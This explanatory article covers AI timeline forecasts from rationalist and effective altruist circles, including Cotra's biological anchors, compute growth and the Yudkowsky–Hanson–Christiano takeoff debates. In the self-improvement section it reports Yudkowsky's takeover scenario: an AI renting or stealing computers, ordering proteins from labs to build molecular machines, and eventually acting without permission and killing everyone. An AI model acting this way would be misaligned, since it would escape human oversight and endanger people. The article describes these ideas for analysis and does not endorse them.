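# Rationalist and effective altruist forecasts of AI timelines, and the hardware, energy and economic limits on them

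## Who makes these forecasts and what they predict

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing any job that a person can do at a computer. Much of the best-known public work on timelines comes from two overlapping communities, the rationalists and the effective altruists, and from a few small research organisations that share donors, staff or readers with them. Their forecasts range from a few years away to the second half of the century. Academic surveys and forecasting platforms also produce forecasts, often with some of the same participants.

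### The two communities

The rationalist community grew up around LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in 2009 for people who wanted to reason more accurately. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had earlier co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) writes that MIRI's researchers worked chiefly on the idea that machines able to improve their own intelligence will do so at an accelerating rate, until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. The statistician I. J. Good had already reasoned in 1966 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can, and those would design even better ones.

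Effective altruism began in Oxford around 2010, among philosophers who wanted to use evidence and reason to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Members at first favoured global health charities. Many later adopted longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Thorstad argues that belief in runaway machine intelligence helped move a large share of giving from global health to preventing an AI catastrophe. Members debate these questions on the EA Forum, and many posts there also appear on LessWrong.

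The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It started as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). For most of its history, it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that it has directed more than $4 billion to global health, animal rights, AI safety and the effective altruism community.

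### The research groups

Four organisations supply most of the numbers in the current debate, and their links to the communities differ in kind.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit, collects data on AI models, chips and data centres and builds tests of AI ability. Its link to the rationalist and effective altruist movements is mostly financial. The grants from Coefficient Giving listed in Epoch AI's *Funders* add up to about $48 million since June 2022, nearly half of it from a single grant in October 2026. Epoch also earns money from consulting and commissioned work for clients including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government, and it holds part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares. It takes no position on whether faster AI progress is good. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), one co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, while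 another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which makes data for training AI to automate jobs.

The AI Futures Project has much closer ties to the rationalist and effective altruist communities. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AGI's arrival. Most of its funding comes from one large individual donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes the wealth of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, left a philosophy doctorate to work at two research groups in those communities, AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, and later worked at OpenAI. One of the project's research leads was previously at MIRI, and its chief of staff once managed operations at EA Funds, an effective altruist grantmaker.

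METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do and assesses whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its donors are more mixed, and include the Pew Charitable Trusts, a funding initiative housed at TED, and pooled funds with effective altruist roots, such as Longview Philanthropy. It refuses money from AI companies but uses free access to their models. Its ties to effective altruism come through its staff as much as its funding. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote Open Philanthropy's best-known timelines report, now works at METR.

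Forethought, the least well known of the four, studies what the transition to very capable AI would involve. Its researchers have included William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) set a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about thirteen full-time staff. It directed donors to a payment page run by Giving What We Can, an effective altruist organization whose members pledge to donate part of their income.

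People funded from the same source still disagree about AI. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Besiroglu all worked at Epoch before Mechanize, and in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) they reply to critics who tell them that their company will destroy the world. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett still calls himself an effective altruist but rejects the community's majority view that AI development should slow down. He says a prominent member publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" for co-founding the company. This is only his account of one dispute, which was about speeding AI up rather than when it will arrive, but it suggests that dissenters face social penalties.

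Other dissenters are just as close to the centre of these communities. Thorstad wrote his attack on the singularity hypothesis at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre with close ties to effective altruism. The EA Forum post *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* predicts that AGI will not even be imminent by then. Many people have also dropped the effective altruist label, according to another Forum post, *The soul of EA is in trouble*, which describes a "tidal wave" of people who now say only that they work on AI safety.

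### Why the date matters to them

These communities want to spend their limited money and working years where they will do the most good, and for AI that depends on how soon they expect AGI. Someone who expects it in five years will fund work that produces results within that time, such as testing the models that companies are about to release, while someone who expects it in forty has time to train doctoral students and build institutions.

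Open Philanthropy commissioned Cotra's 2020 report for this reason. Reviewing the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, the widely read rationalist blogger Scott Alexander noted that the funder called it "informal" although it was 169 pages long and would probably affect millions of dollars in grants. Expectations about AI have since reshaped whole funds. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* announces the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, whose successor will for now support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it relates to AI.

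The forecasts also influence careers and policy advice. In an appeal for donations, the AI Futures Project (2025) reported about 35 tabletop exercises, role-playing games in which participants act out the arrival of AGI. The intended players include AI companies and policymakers. Two participants told the organisers that the exercise had led them to change career path. Epoch has advised the EU AI Office and Britain's technology ministry, though it makes no policy recommendations of its own.

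### What the forecasts are forecasts of

Cotra gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. People usually quote only the median, 2052, which leaves out the 10% chance of a much earlier date and the roughly 20% chance that transformative AI won't arrive this century.

Transformative AI, which she forecasts, means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across nearly all tasks. Takeoff is the period from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did the most to spread the term, called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days and moderate if it lasted months or years. Timelines and takeoff speeds are separate predictions, so a person can consistently expect AGI to come late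 and the takeoff to be fast.

"Nearly all tasks" is ambiguous about whether physical work counts, and this can shift a forecast by decades. Suppose two forecasters agree that AI will do almost any remote work by 2032 and that robots will match people at plumbing, nursing and construction around 2060. If one defines AGI by remote work alone and the other includes physical work, they will forecast AGI in 2032 and 2060 respectively, a 28-year gap that comes entirely from their definitions.

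Some forecasts, however, differ even when the forecasters use the same definition. When Barnett and Erdil were both at Epoch, they debated when the American economy would grow by more than 5% in a year, a question that does not mention AGI. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, on the EA Forum, reports a median of 2035 to 2040 for Barnett and 2055 to 2060 for Erdil. Physical tasks matter in this dispute too, but the issue is how hard they will be for AI rather than whether a definition includes them. Erdil thinks that common sense, acting independently over time and routine physical work will prove harder for AI than mathematics or coding has. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with what people find easy, and thinks evolution suggests that some everyday abilities are deeply complex.

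### Counting the inputs

Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Alexander gives the example that if a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it performs 10²⁴ FLOP over the roughly 10⁹ seconds of childhood and adolescence.

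A FLOP also goes further as methods improve. Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance at recognising images fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. On that task, one FLOP in 2019 did the work of 44 in 2012. Effective compute takes this into account by multiplying the physical compute by the gain in methods since a chosen base year:

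**effective compute = spending × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain**

FLOP per dollar depends on the hardware. Effective compute is the product of the three factors, so their doubling rates add. If spending doubles every two years and each of the other two factors doubles every two and a half, effective compute doubles 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 times a year, or grows about 2.5 times annually.

Those rates are close to Cotra's assumptions in 2020, as Astral Codex Ten reports them, and they are enough for a worked example. A dollar then bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Let the training of a human-level AI require 10³³ FLOP with 2020 methods, a middle value among her estimates. The bill in 2020 would have been 10¹⁶ dollars, or ten quadrillion. By 2040 she thought that someone might spend $100 billion (10¹¹ dollars) on one training run. Twenty years contain eight doublings of FLOP per dollar, a factor of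 256, and on the same schedule algorithms contribute another 256. The product is 10¹¹ × (256 × 10¹⁷) × 256, or about 6.6 × 10³², two-thirds of the requirement, and effective compute passes the full amount within another year. (Her own median is a good deal later because she also gave weight to much larger requirements.)

If hardware stays at its 2020 level while the other two factors keep growing as before, the product in 2040 is only 2.6 × 10³⁰. It reaches the requirement around 2050, a delay of only about nine years, but by then a single training run costs about $2.8 trillion. The forecast then depends on whether anyone could pay for the run.

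Present growth is faster than Cotra assumed, at least in spending. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure is growing about fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year. These totals include running models for customers as well as training them, so they are not comparable with the price of one training run. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a figure that already combines the first two factors of the identity. The two companies are therefore taking a larger share of the chip supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, which leaves room for this to continue for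 a while.

The identity is true by definition, but it doesn't specify how much effective compute AGI would take, or whether any amount would be enough. It also makes the three factors look independent, but researchers need compute to find better algorithms, and a company that earns more from better models can spend more on the next one.

### The charge and the five views

The computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that rationalists and effective altruists treat intelligence as an abstraction and forget that computation is physical and requires chips, energy and money. He concludes that neither AGI nor runaway self-improvement will happen, because steady improvement takes exponentially growing resources.

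The people on the various sides of this dispute hold five main views:

- **Self-improvement needs little new hardware.** Yudkowsky and others around MIRI expect that an AI able to improve its own software could pass far beyond human ability on roughly the computers that already exist.
- **Available computing power sets the date.** Cotra and those who build on her work estimate how much compute it would take to train a human-level or transformative AI, and then ask when somebody could afford it.
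- **Measured trends give the date.** Forecasters such as those at the AI Futures Project draw on measurements of what AI systems can already do, including METR's, and extend the trend forward.
- **Automating the wider economy will take decades.** Erdil and others who think like him expect AI to transform economic life, but only as it learns the great range of ordinary work that people do, much of it physical.
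- **Physical limits rule out AGI.** Dettmers holds that chips have almost stopped improving in any way that matters, and he wrote in December 2025 that scaling had perhaps one or two years left.

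## The view that a self-improving AI would need little new hardware

Yudkowsky expects an AI that is better at computer science than its makers to get most of its early gains from software. A program can rewrite code in minutes, while a chip factory takes years to build, so the decisive improvements could come before anyone has made new chips for the AI. This is now usually called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software while the stock of chips stays fixed.

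### From Good's argument to a rate of return

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), in which Good argued that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion". That follows only if the improvements don't shrink too quickly from one machine to the next. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, intelligence would approach a limit. The philosopher David Chalmers called the missing premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

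*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recasts the premise as a question about returns on investment. An AI thinks about how to improve itself, and each improvement makes it better at finding the next. Yudkowsky borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. For an AI, k is the further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible. If k is 0.5, one unit leads to half a unit, then a quarter, and the total never passes 2, while if k is 0.9, the total never passes 10. If k is 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and after fifty rounds the gain per round is about 117 times the initial one.

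In what Yudkowsky calls a "fizzle", performance rises only with the logarithm of the work put in. A million units of work produce about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those 13.8 units adds roughly 0.00001 more. Dettmers's claim that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources is similar. In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it is for the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually. In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly.

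The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. Yudkowsky points out that an investment returning 100-fold in a year is far worse than one returning 1.001-fold in an hour, which grows more than 6,000-fold in a year if reinvested every hour. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly because the reaction could not sustain itself without the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Waiting for new chip factories would similarly slow an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky claims that an AI could grow without waiting for them.

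So he expects the AI to rely at first on software and any computers it can rent or steal. In his illustrative scenario, it then learns to predict how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machines. Those machines make the faster processors without using present-day chip factories.

### What brains show about the returns

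Nobody can measure k for an AI that does not exist yet, so Yudkowsky looks to the evolution of human intelligence. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same gross anatomy. By his rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to go from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to reach *Homo sapiens*. If each step in intelligence had required ten times the resources of the one before, the second interval should have been far longer than the first, and our brains should be enormous.

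Yudkowsky also has a subtler argument based on energy. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with slightly less. If extra thinking were of little value, selection would favour a smaller brain and the saved energy would go elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Hominid brains grew instead. He argues that better mental "algorithms" must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable, which is the kind of feedback an intelligence explosion needs. He admits that this shows the direction of the effect but very little about its size.

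Evolution got these results with crude methods. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N*, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations if it does. For a 3% advantage among 500,000 individuals, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. An engineer who sees that a change helps can adopt it immediately, and can also plan several changes that are useful only together. Yudkowsky concludes that engineers should be able to reach the same designs more easily than natural selection did.

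Yudkowsky discusses another reading of the fossil record at length. Humans have spaceships and chimpanzees don't, but no single human brain invented the spaceship. Speech and writing let billions of people add to a common stock of knowledge, and perhaps most of our advantage came from crossing that threshold, which can only be crossed once. Yudkowsky agrees that our ancestors crossed thresholds of this sort, but he doubts that so young a species has crossed all of them, since an AI could do things we can't, such as copying a skill directly from one mind to another or rewriting its own code. That is a fair reason to expect further thresholds, but it doesn't show how much work an early human-level AI would need to reach the next one, and a single lineage of apes is too little evidence for a good estimate.

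### One project or the whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Yudkowsky in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011. MIRI later collected both debates in a book. Scott Alexander, who followed the posts as they appeared, recalls in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent many things and each invention makes others possible.

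Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected extraordinary growth. He counted earlier jumps in the growth rate, which came with animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and inferred that another might be due. The jump would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double in a week to a month, compared with roughly fifteen years when Yudkowsky wrote. The two men disagreed about whether one project could keep that growth to itself.

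Yudkowsky thought that one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others, and argued that competition between countries is a poor guide to this. Knowledge spreads across borders, so a country that leads in technology rarely pulls far ahead of the rest, and China can grow faster than Australia by importing knowledge developed elsewhere. Hominids did pull far ahead of chimpanzees, which could not acquire hominid genes. The dispute therefore depends on whether rival AI projects would resemble trading countries or separate species. If their designs differ so much that one AI cannot use another's improvements, and the leading groups keep their work secret, a lead of seven days could become impossible to close. Hanson expected AIs to be similar enough to trade code and skills, so an innovator would earn more by selling an improvement than by keeping it secret.

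Yudkowsky's favourite illustration of how one project could outdo the research of the entire human race was a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves. He argued that discussion and majority vote are a poor way to combine thought, whereas copies of an AI could share everything they knew. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions during the game, and conceded that this substantially weakened the example. The team had also played far better than its best members could have done alone, which supports Hanson's position.

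They also disagreed about method. Hanson distrusted new abstractions that nobody had tested on familiar cases. Yudkowsky replied that a trend measured while humans did all the research is weak evidence about what happens once an AI does it, much as the trade-off between inflation and unemployment shifted when governments tried to exploit it. Both objections are reasonable, and together they leave little evidence that could settle the question in advance.

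AI has since developed more as Hanson pictured it. Several companies use broadly similar methods, and their progress has required billions of dollars' worth of hardware. In 2013 Yudkowsky still expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", and he thought it pointless to predict its arrival from growth in computing power. He later made the same objection to Cotra's forecast. But the debate was about what happens once AIs do most of the work of improving AI, and competition between firms run by people is only partial evidence about that.

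### Christiano's slow takeoff

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, made the gradual view testable. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%, compared with around 3% now. The label "slow" is confusing because a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale, as AI Impacts sets it out, lasts decades or centuries, while Christiano's could take only a few years. Christiano's slow takeoff would also bring upheaval earlier, because weaker AI would already be transforming the economy.

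His main reason is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody builds it first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very powerful, and its effects would be visible in the economy.

Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano directly, in a conversation that MIRI (2021) published that November. He accepted that powerful AI would have precursors but denied that they would have nearly as much effect. AlphaGo, he said, added little to existing AI technology, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. He also argued that chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery but have not come close to reaching the Moon. He doubted that weaker AI would get the chance to remake the economy, because designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, for example, changes little when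 approval and manufacture take much longer. He therefore expected economic growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI could act without anyone's permission, at which point he thought it would kill everyone.

Christiano replied to the chimpanzee example that evolution did not select for the ability to do science, so the usefulness of brains could jump while what it did select for improved smoothly. He argued that AI companies try to make their systems useful at every stage, and that what people optimise for usually improves step by step. Yudkowsky thought Christiano was explaining away the one relevant case and then relying on an intuition that progress is smooth. He took the difference between chimpanzees and humans to show that a small change in design can make many kinds of work possible at once, and he saw no reason why AI developers should spend years earning money from lesser designs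 before they found such a change.

The evolutionary evidence fits both accounts, so it doesn't show which is right. Christiano's definition ties takeoff speed to timelines. Anyone who expects world output to double within a single year soon after 2030 has to expect 19% annual growth to begin almost at once, or accept that takeoff will be fast by his standard. Takeoff could also count as fast if regulation and slow adoption hold output down while AI itself improves smoothly.

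### Twenty watts and the hardware overhang

A human body runs on about 100 watts, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, note in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The brain uses a fifth of that, about 20 watts, while a modern data centre draws as much electricity as a small city. The brain therefore shows that physics allows human-level intelligence on the power of a dim light bulb, and that present AI systems use far more power than the minimum that intelligence requires. Researchers dispute how much better than a brain a computer could be, but the argument holds even if a computer could be no better.

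The hardware such an AI would need depends on how much computation the brain does. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) argues that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s should be more than enough, and gives a 75% chance that a 2023 gaming PC with one high-end graphics card could run an AI as good at science as John von Neumann. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for AI at human parity, 3,000 times more. Yudkowsky suggested that far less might be enough. He said that he would not be surprised if a home computer from 1995 were enough in the end, and that a superintelligence could probably manage with a 286, a chip from 1982. The post calls the 286 claim doubtful, because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory and is too slow even to process live video.

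If running an AGI takes little computing power, a much more efficient design could run immediately, in large numbers, on chips that companies had already bought for less efficient AI. This is called a hardware overhang. An overhang can also arise without a new design, because training an AI usually takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Suppose a company trains an AGI with 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. Its chips must deliver about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and they are free for other work when training ends. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and ignoring memory limits, the chips could run about 116,000 copies at once, the equivalent of a large research institute. At the Metaculus figure they could run 39, the equivalent of a small team.

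Some people concluded from the overhang that it would be safer to build powerful AI early, while chips were scarce and the first systems would need most of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made this argument in 2023. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that needs a large share of the world's computers might still be clever enough to find designs that need far fewer. They also observe that Altman then began building far more hardware himself. Yudkowsky had already noted in 2013 that a hardware-heavy path could fit his view, because if the first advanced AI runs poor algorithms on a huge number of chips, there is more to gain from better algorithms. The AI industry's enormous spending on computers is therefore weaker evidence against him than it looks.

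Christiano accepts much of this. In 2018 he called it conceivable that an AI no smarter than a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outperform people at both. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly anyone would arrive at such a design.

### How fast an AI could find the design

The 20-watt brain shows that intelligence can run on little power. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it, so it is no evidence that such an efficient design can be found quickly. When Yudkowsky made his remark about the 1995 computer, he added that people might need a hundred or a thousand years to get close to that limit. A fast takeoff depends on AI finding such a design in months or less.

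*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* tries to estimate the minimum time self-improvement would take. An AI that improves its design has to train the new version, and the post assumes that each new level of ability takes ten times as much computation as the last. It estimates that all the world's high-end AI chips, fewer than a million when it was written, could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human-level AI took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the next level would take about two and a half hours on all of those chips, the one after that a day, and the third ten days. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP, even the first step would take ten days. The stock of chips has grown a great deal since, which shortens these times, but each step would still take ten times as long as the one before unless the AI also reduced the computation needed for training. Yudkowsky expects a large and sudden reduction of that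 kind, which the post considers unlikely.

Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario mostly avoided this cost because the AI edited its own code. He and Soares now stress that modern AIs are "grown rather than crafted". Training sets the billions of numbers that make up such a system, and nobody, including the system itself, can yet read and correct them like a program. To improve itself, a present-day AI would have to run training experiments, as its makers do, or invent a different kind of AI whose workings it could edit.

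The outside world may also cause delays. Yudkowsky granted that faster thinkers would not speed up particle physics much, since physicists must wait for accelerators, and that slow instruments might prevent the fastest kind of intelligence explosion. He expected a superintelligence to get around this by learning far more from existing data, and to use protein folding as a route to molecular factories. AI can now predict many protein structures well enough to replace laboratory methods, but molecular factories have not followed. The systems that make these predictions are specialised and were not designed to build such factories, so this does not refute his scenario, though it does show that prediction is only one of the steps.

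He also suggested checking how heavily a field uses its equipment to tell whether it is short of thought or equipment. Most laboratories close at night, so their researchers must be the bottleneck, whereas astronomers schedule every minute of telescope time. AI companies run their chips around the clock, so by this test AI research is already short of equipment, and an AI doing research would compete with its human colleagues for time on the same chips.

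## The view that available computing power sets the date

If AI research is short of chips, the arrival of AGI may depend mainly on when somebody can afford enough of them. Forecasters who reason this way usually use the human brain to estimate how much computing power AGI would need.

### From running a brain to training one

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the argument its best-known early form in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated the retina's computing power from programs of the day that could do some of what it does, then scaled the result up to the whole brain and got about 10¹³ calculations per second. He extrapolated the fall in computer prices and expected a supercomputer to reach that speed by 2010 and a personal computer by 2030.

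Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used much the same method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He put the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected human-level AI in 2029. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, also reasoned from growth in computing power. At the end of 2011 he gave a probability distribution that peaked in 2025, with a mean of 2028.

Supercomputers passed the speed Moravec estimated for human-level AI well before 2010, but human-level AI did not follow. That speed is only enough to run a mind. Someone first has to create the program, usually by training it, which takes more computation than running it. Astral Codex Ten estimates that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, on the kind of computer that runs it would have taken tens or hundreds of years.

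Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train one transformative AI (TAI) model with the algorithms of 2020, and asked when a project could afford that much. According to Astral Codex Ten, she thought it more likely that many interacting systems would transform the world together, but she took the single training run as a central estimate.

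### Six guesses at the training requirement

Cotra began with the brain's computing speed, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A figure near the middle comes from about 10¹⁵ synapses, each firing roughly once a second and performing about one FLOP each time. Human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, so she multiplied by ten and assumed that a transformative model would need about 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of experience.

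Cotra then asked how much training data a neural network of that size would need. Networks in 2020 used between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter (a number that training adjusts) to process each input. From this ratio, she estimated that the network would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. She used measurements of how existing networks learn to work out how many data points it would need.

The length of a data point was her largest uncertainty. She called it the effective horizon length, which Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains as roughly the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. A model that predicts the next word finds out immediately. A model learning to run a company might have to wait years. The requirement is then:

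**training FLOP = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per data point × number of data points**

For a horizon of 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, and 10¹⁴ data points, the product is 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴, or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. This matches Cotra's median for medium horizons, which range from 17 minutes to about twelve days. Short horizons start at one second, and long ones extend to 32 years.

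Cotra saw good reasons to expect either very short or very long training horizons. A program that handles customer calls can probably learn from a few seconds or minutes of conversation at a time. But a transformative model may have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability based on how whole lives turned out. Researchers might avoid such long trials by having the model imitate experts, rewarding steps that people judge promising, or teaching it short pieces of reasoning that it can string together. For instance, OpenAI's system for the video game Dota beat strong players in games of about 20 minutes after training with a horizon of two minutes.

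A calculation in Cotra's report shows how strongly the average horizon depends on the mix of short and long tasks in the training data. Suppose a fixed share of the data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of the remainder to tasks ten times as long, and so on. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80%, and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

Her other three estimates, or anchors, start from different biological quantities. The lifetime anchor takes the 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while growing up and multiplies it by 1,000, because AI systems learn much less from each experience than children do. A person would have needed about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. The evolution anchor adds up the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time over 10¹⁶ seconds, each with a nematode worm's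 nervous system performing about 10⁴ FLOP/s, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The genome anchor gives the model as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but trains it with horizons of years. Cotra doubted that researchers could find such a compact design. A mouse's genome is about the same size, so similar reasoning implied that somebody could have spent little more than $2 million to train a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games quickly, but nobody had trained one.

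| Anchor | What the estimate rests on | Median FLOP, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, with horizons of years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
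| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | The work of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | A requirement larger than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

The lifetime median in the table is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra ruled out amounts of compute that companies had already used. DeepMind had trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP for roughly $1 million. She thought some company would probably have built transformative AI already if that much compute, or up to a hundred times as much, had been enough. This removed about 30% of the probability under the lifetime anchor and about 3% under the short-horizon anchor.

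Cotra made clear that the weights are judgments. She thought someone could defend giving "none of these" a 25% probability, but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. Her main evidence was that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution had used to produce the same abilities.

### When somebody can pay

Cotra then forecast three trends that would make these amounts of computation affordable, and she set a limit on each. In her model, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, but hardware stops improving after a gain of six orders of magnitude. Algorithmic progress halves the computation required every two to three years, up to a total of between two and five orders of magnitude depending on the anchor. Spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2025 and then doubles every two years, but never exceeds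 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

In 2021 that ceiling was about $233 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*. This is high by historical standards, since the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about half as large a share of the American economy at its peak. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* estimates that a national project on the scale of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is more than the lifetime anchor requires, but a fiftieth of the short-horizon median.

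These limits slow the growth of effective compute in stages. At first it grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes 2.6 years. Spending reaches the ceiling in the early 2040s and can then rise only as fast as GDP, which Cotra assumed would grow 3% a year. Effective compute then grows about 1.8-fold a year, or tenfold every four years. *Examining evolution as an upper bound for AGI timelines* points out that algorithmic gains run out after about 45 years and hardware gains after about 50. From around 2070, only GDP growth is left, and the next tenfold increase would take 78 years.

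The limits matter most for the largest requirements. With hardware at its maximum, 1% of GDP in 2100 would buy roughly 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP. Cotra capped algorithmic improvement under the evolution anchor at five orders of magnitude, which raises the effective total to 2 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, only about twice the anchor's median requirement of 10⁴¹. The anchor's probability therefore reaches 50% only around 2090 and changes little after that.

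Combining the anchors gives the median of 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting false precision. Epoch AI reports that she thought the model's probabilities were too high for the next few years, when regulation or some unforeseen obstacle might delay a project that could afford the compute. She thought they were too low for later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then. The model already accounts for prices, budgets and an end to hardware progress, though critics can argue that she set these limits too high.

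### How a gap in compute becomes a number of years

An example with invented round numbers shows which of these assumptions matter most. Suppose that AGI needs 100,000 times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far, a gap of five orders of magnitude. Let physical compute grow fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and the gap closes in

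5 ÷ log₁₀(12) ≈ 4.6 years.

If spending growth slows and physical compute grows only 1.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and closing the gap takes 5 ÷ log₁₀(4.5), or about 7.7 years. The slowdown adds only three years because software still improves at its old rate. But researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, which use chips, so software progress could slow too. If it also fell to 1.5-fold a year, closing the gap would take about 14 years.

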